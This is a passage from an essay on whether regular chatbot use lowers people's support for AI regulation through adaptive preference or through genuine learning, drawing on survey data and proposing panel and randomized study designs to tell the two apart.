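Even an excellent experiment showing that a year of using AI lowers support for regulation would establish a causal effect but not an adaptive preference, which, as Elster defines it in *Sour grapes*, depends on what caused the change. The users might have learned something true. Breakey deliberately leaves discovering an activity's satisfactions by trying it off his list of mechanisms. A woman who finds that a chatbot saves her an hour a day, for example, has learned that a rule restricting it would be a bigger loss to her than she had supposed.

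Rutgers collected data relevant to whether users actually learned something. It asked people if they understood the basics of how AI works, then had them judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate.

| | Say they understand the basics | Average score on 12 statements |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 82% | 49% |
| All adults | 59% | 48% |

The second row includes the daily users, who are 27% of adults. Among other adults, about 50% say they understand the basics, and the average score is still close to 48%. So daily users are about 32 percentage points more likely to say they understand AI, but on average they get only roughly a tenth of a statement more right. Random guessing would average 50%.

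This weakens the argument that users want fewer rules because they understand the technology better. General knowledge of the kind Rutgers tested hardly differs between users and other people, so it can't explain much of a difference in their views. In April 2026, however, YouGov found that 41% of daily users knew what "LLM" stands for (large language model), compared with 34% of the public. Some of that 7-point lead may come from age, since 60% of Generation Z knew it and only 18% of baby boomers did.

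The Rutgers result doesn't show that users have learned nothing, because people can learn the useful lessons from a year with a chatbot, such as which of their tasks it does well and which answers need checking, without knowing how it works. The result also doesn't show that confident users want less regulation, because Rutgers hasn't published that group's views on regulation separately.

A one-time poll also doesn't show that using AI made people confident. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers report, said that "Use appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge." She may be right, but the comparison between daily users and other adults comes from a one-time survey, and people who were already confident with technology were probably quicker to take up AI. The share of all adults who say they understand the basics rose from 50% to 59% as use spread,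 but a national trend can't show whose confidence grew.

Users can also learn something true about their own chatbot and draw the wrong conclusion about regulation. Suppose a chatbot gives one dangerous answer in every 10,000. A person who asks it three questions a day will get 1,095 answers in a year, with about a 90% chance that none of them is dangerous. If ten million people use the chatbot this way, it will still give more than a million dangerous answers that year. A user who concludes from her own safe year that strict testing is unnecessary has reasoned from too small a sample rather than adapted her preferences.

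If she got a bad answer, she may not have noticed. The Washington AI Network found that 34% of daily users always check AI's answers against another source, compared with 15% of all adults. The other two thirds or so of daily users could miss an error at least some of the time.

### Better ways to find out

The most direct improvement would be a panel survey that asks people about regulation before and after they start using AI. By Pew's figures, a panel of 5,000 people surveyed in the summer of 2024 and again in February 2026 would have included about 800 who started using chatbots in between and another 2,550 who still had not. Judging by how much individuals' answers varied in Annenberg's panel, the difference between the two groups' changes in support would have a margin of error of about 5 points, small enough to detect an 8-point fall most of the time.

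Questioning people at least twice before they start using AI would be better still. If their support for regulation was already falling, their own use of AI can't have caused that earlier fall. The wording should also stay the same throughout. Shoghli and colleagues began their Copilot study at the right time, before employees had any training or access. But they asked employees what they expected in the first survey and what they had experienced in the second, so some of the change in answers could come from the change in wording. A question about government regulation can be worded identically each time.

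To rule out other influences, such as a new job, researchers would have to offer access at random. They could give half of a large group of non-users a free subscription and some lessons, and make the other half wait a year. This would be a much closer test of dependence than the short trials so far. Not everyone would accept the offer, and some people in the waiting group would use free chatbots anyway, which dilutes the result. If the offer raised regular use from 20% to 60%, and support for regulation ended up 3.2 points lower in the group that got it, the estimated effect on the people who used AI because of the offer would be

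3.2 ÷ (0.60 − 0.20) = 8 points

This assumes that the offer affects people's views only by getting them to use AI, and not, for example, by making them grateful for the free subscription. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 3.2-point difference, researchers would need about 3,300 people in each group, or fewer if they also measured everyone's views beforehand. Finding participants gets harder each year because adults who have never used a chatbot are increasingly rare.

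To test whether views reverse, researchers could recruit regular users and pay a random half of them to go without AI for several months. The most dependent users would probably refuse, although the amount each person asked for would be a useful measure of dependence. Results from the first few weeks might also be misleading, because people who miss their chatbot could become more hostile to anything that might restrict it.

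Any of these studies should ask people for their reasons. Breakey reports a test from the philosopher Donald Bruckner, who holds that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. If a user's support for a rule had fallen, an interviewer could tell her what the rule would do and how her view had changed, then ask whether she stood by her new view. Such answers are hard to rely on because adaptation happens without people noticing, and most people can produce a respectable reason for a view they already hold.

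Researchers could partly get around this by asking people in advance what would change their minds. Suppose a woman who is about to start using a medical chatbot says that a trial in which chatbots did as well as doctors would persuade her that licensing was unnecessary. A year later she no longer wants licensing. If such a trial has appeared and she knows about it, she has probably learned something. If there has been no trial, and the main change is that she now uses the chatbot every evening, adaptation is the more likely explanation.
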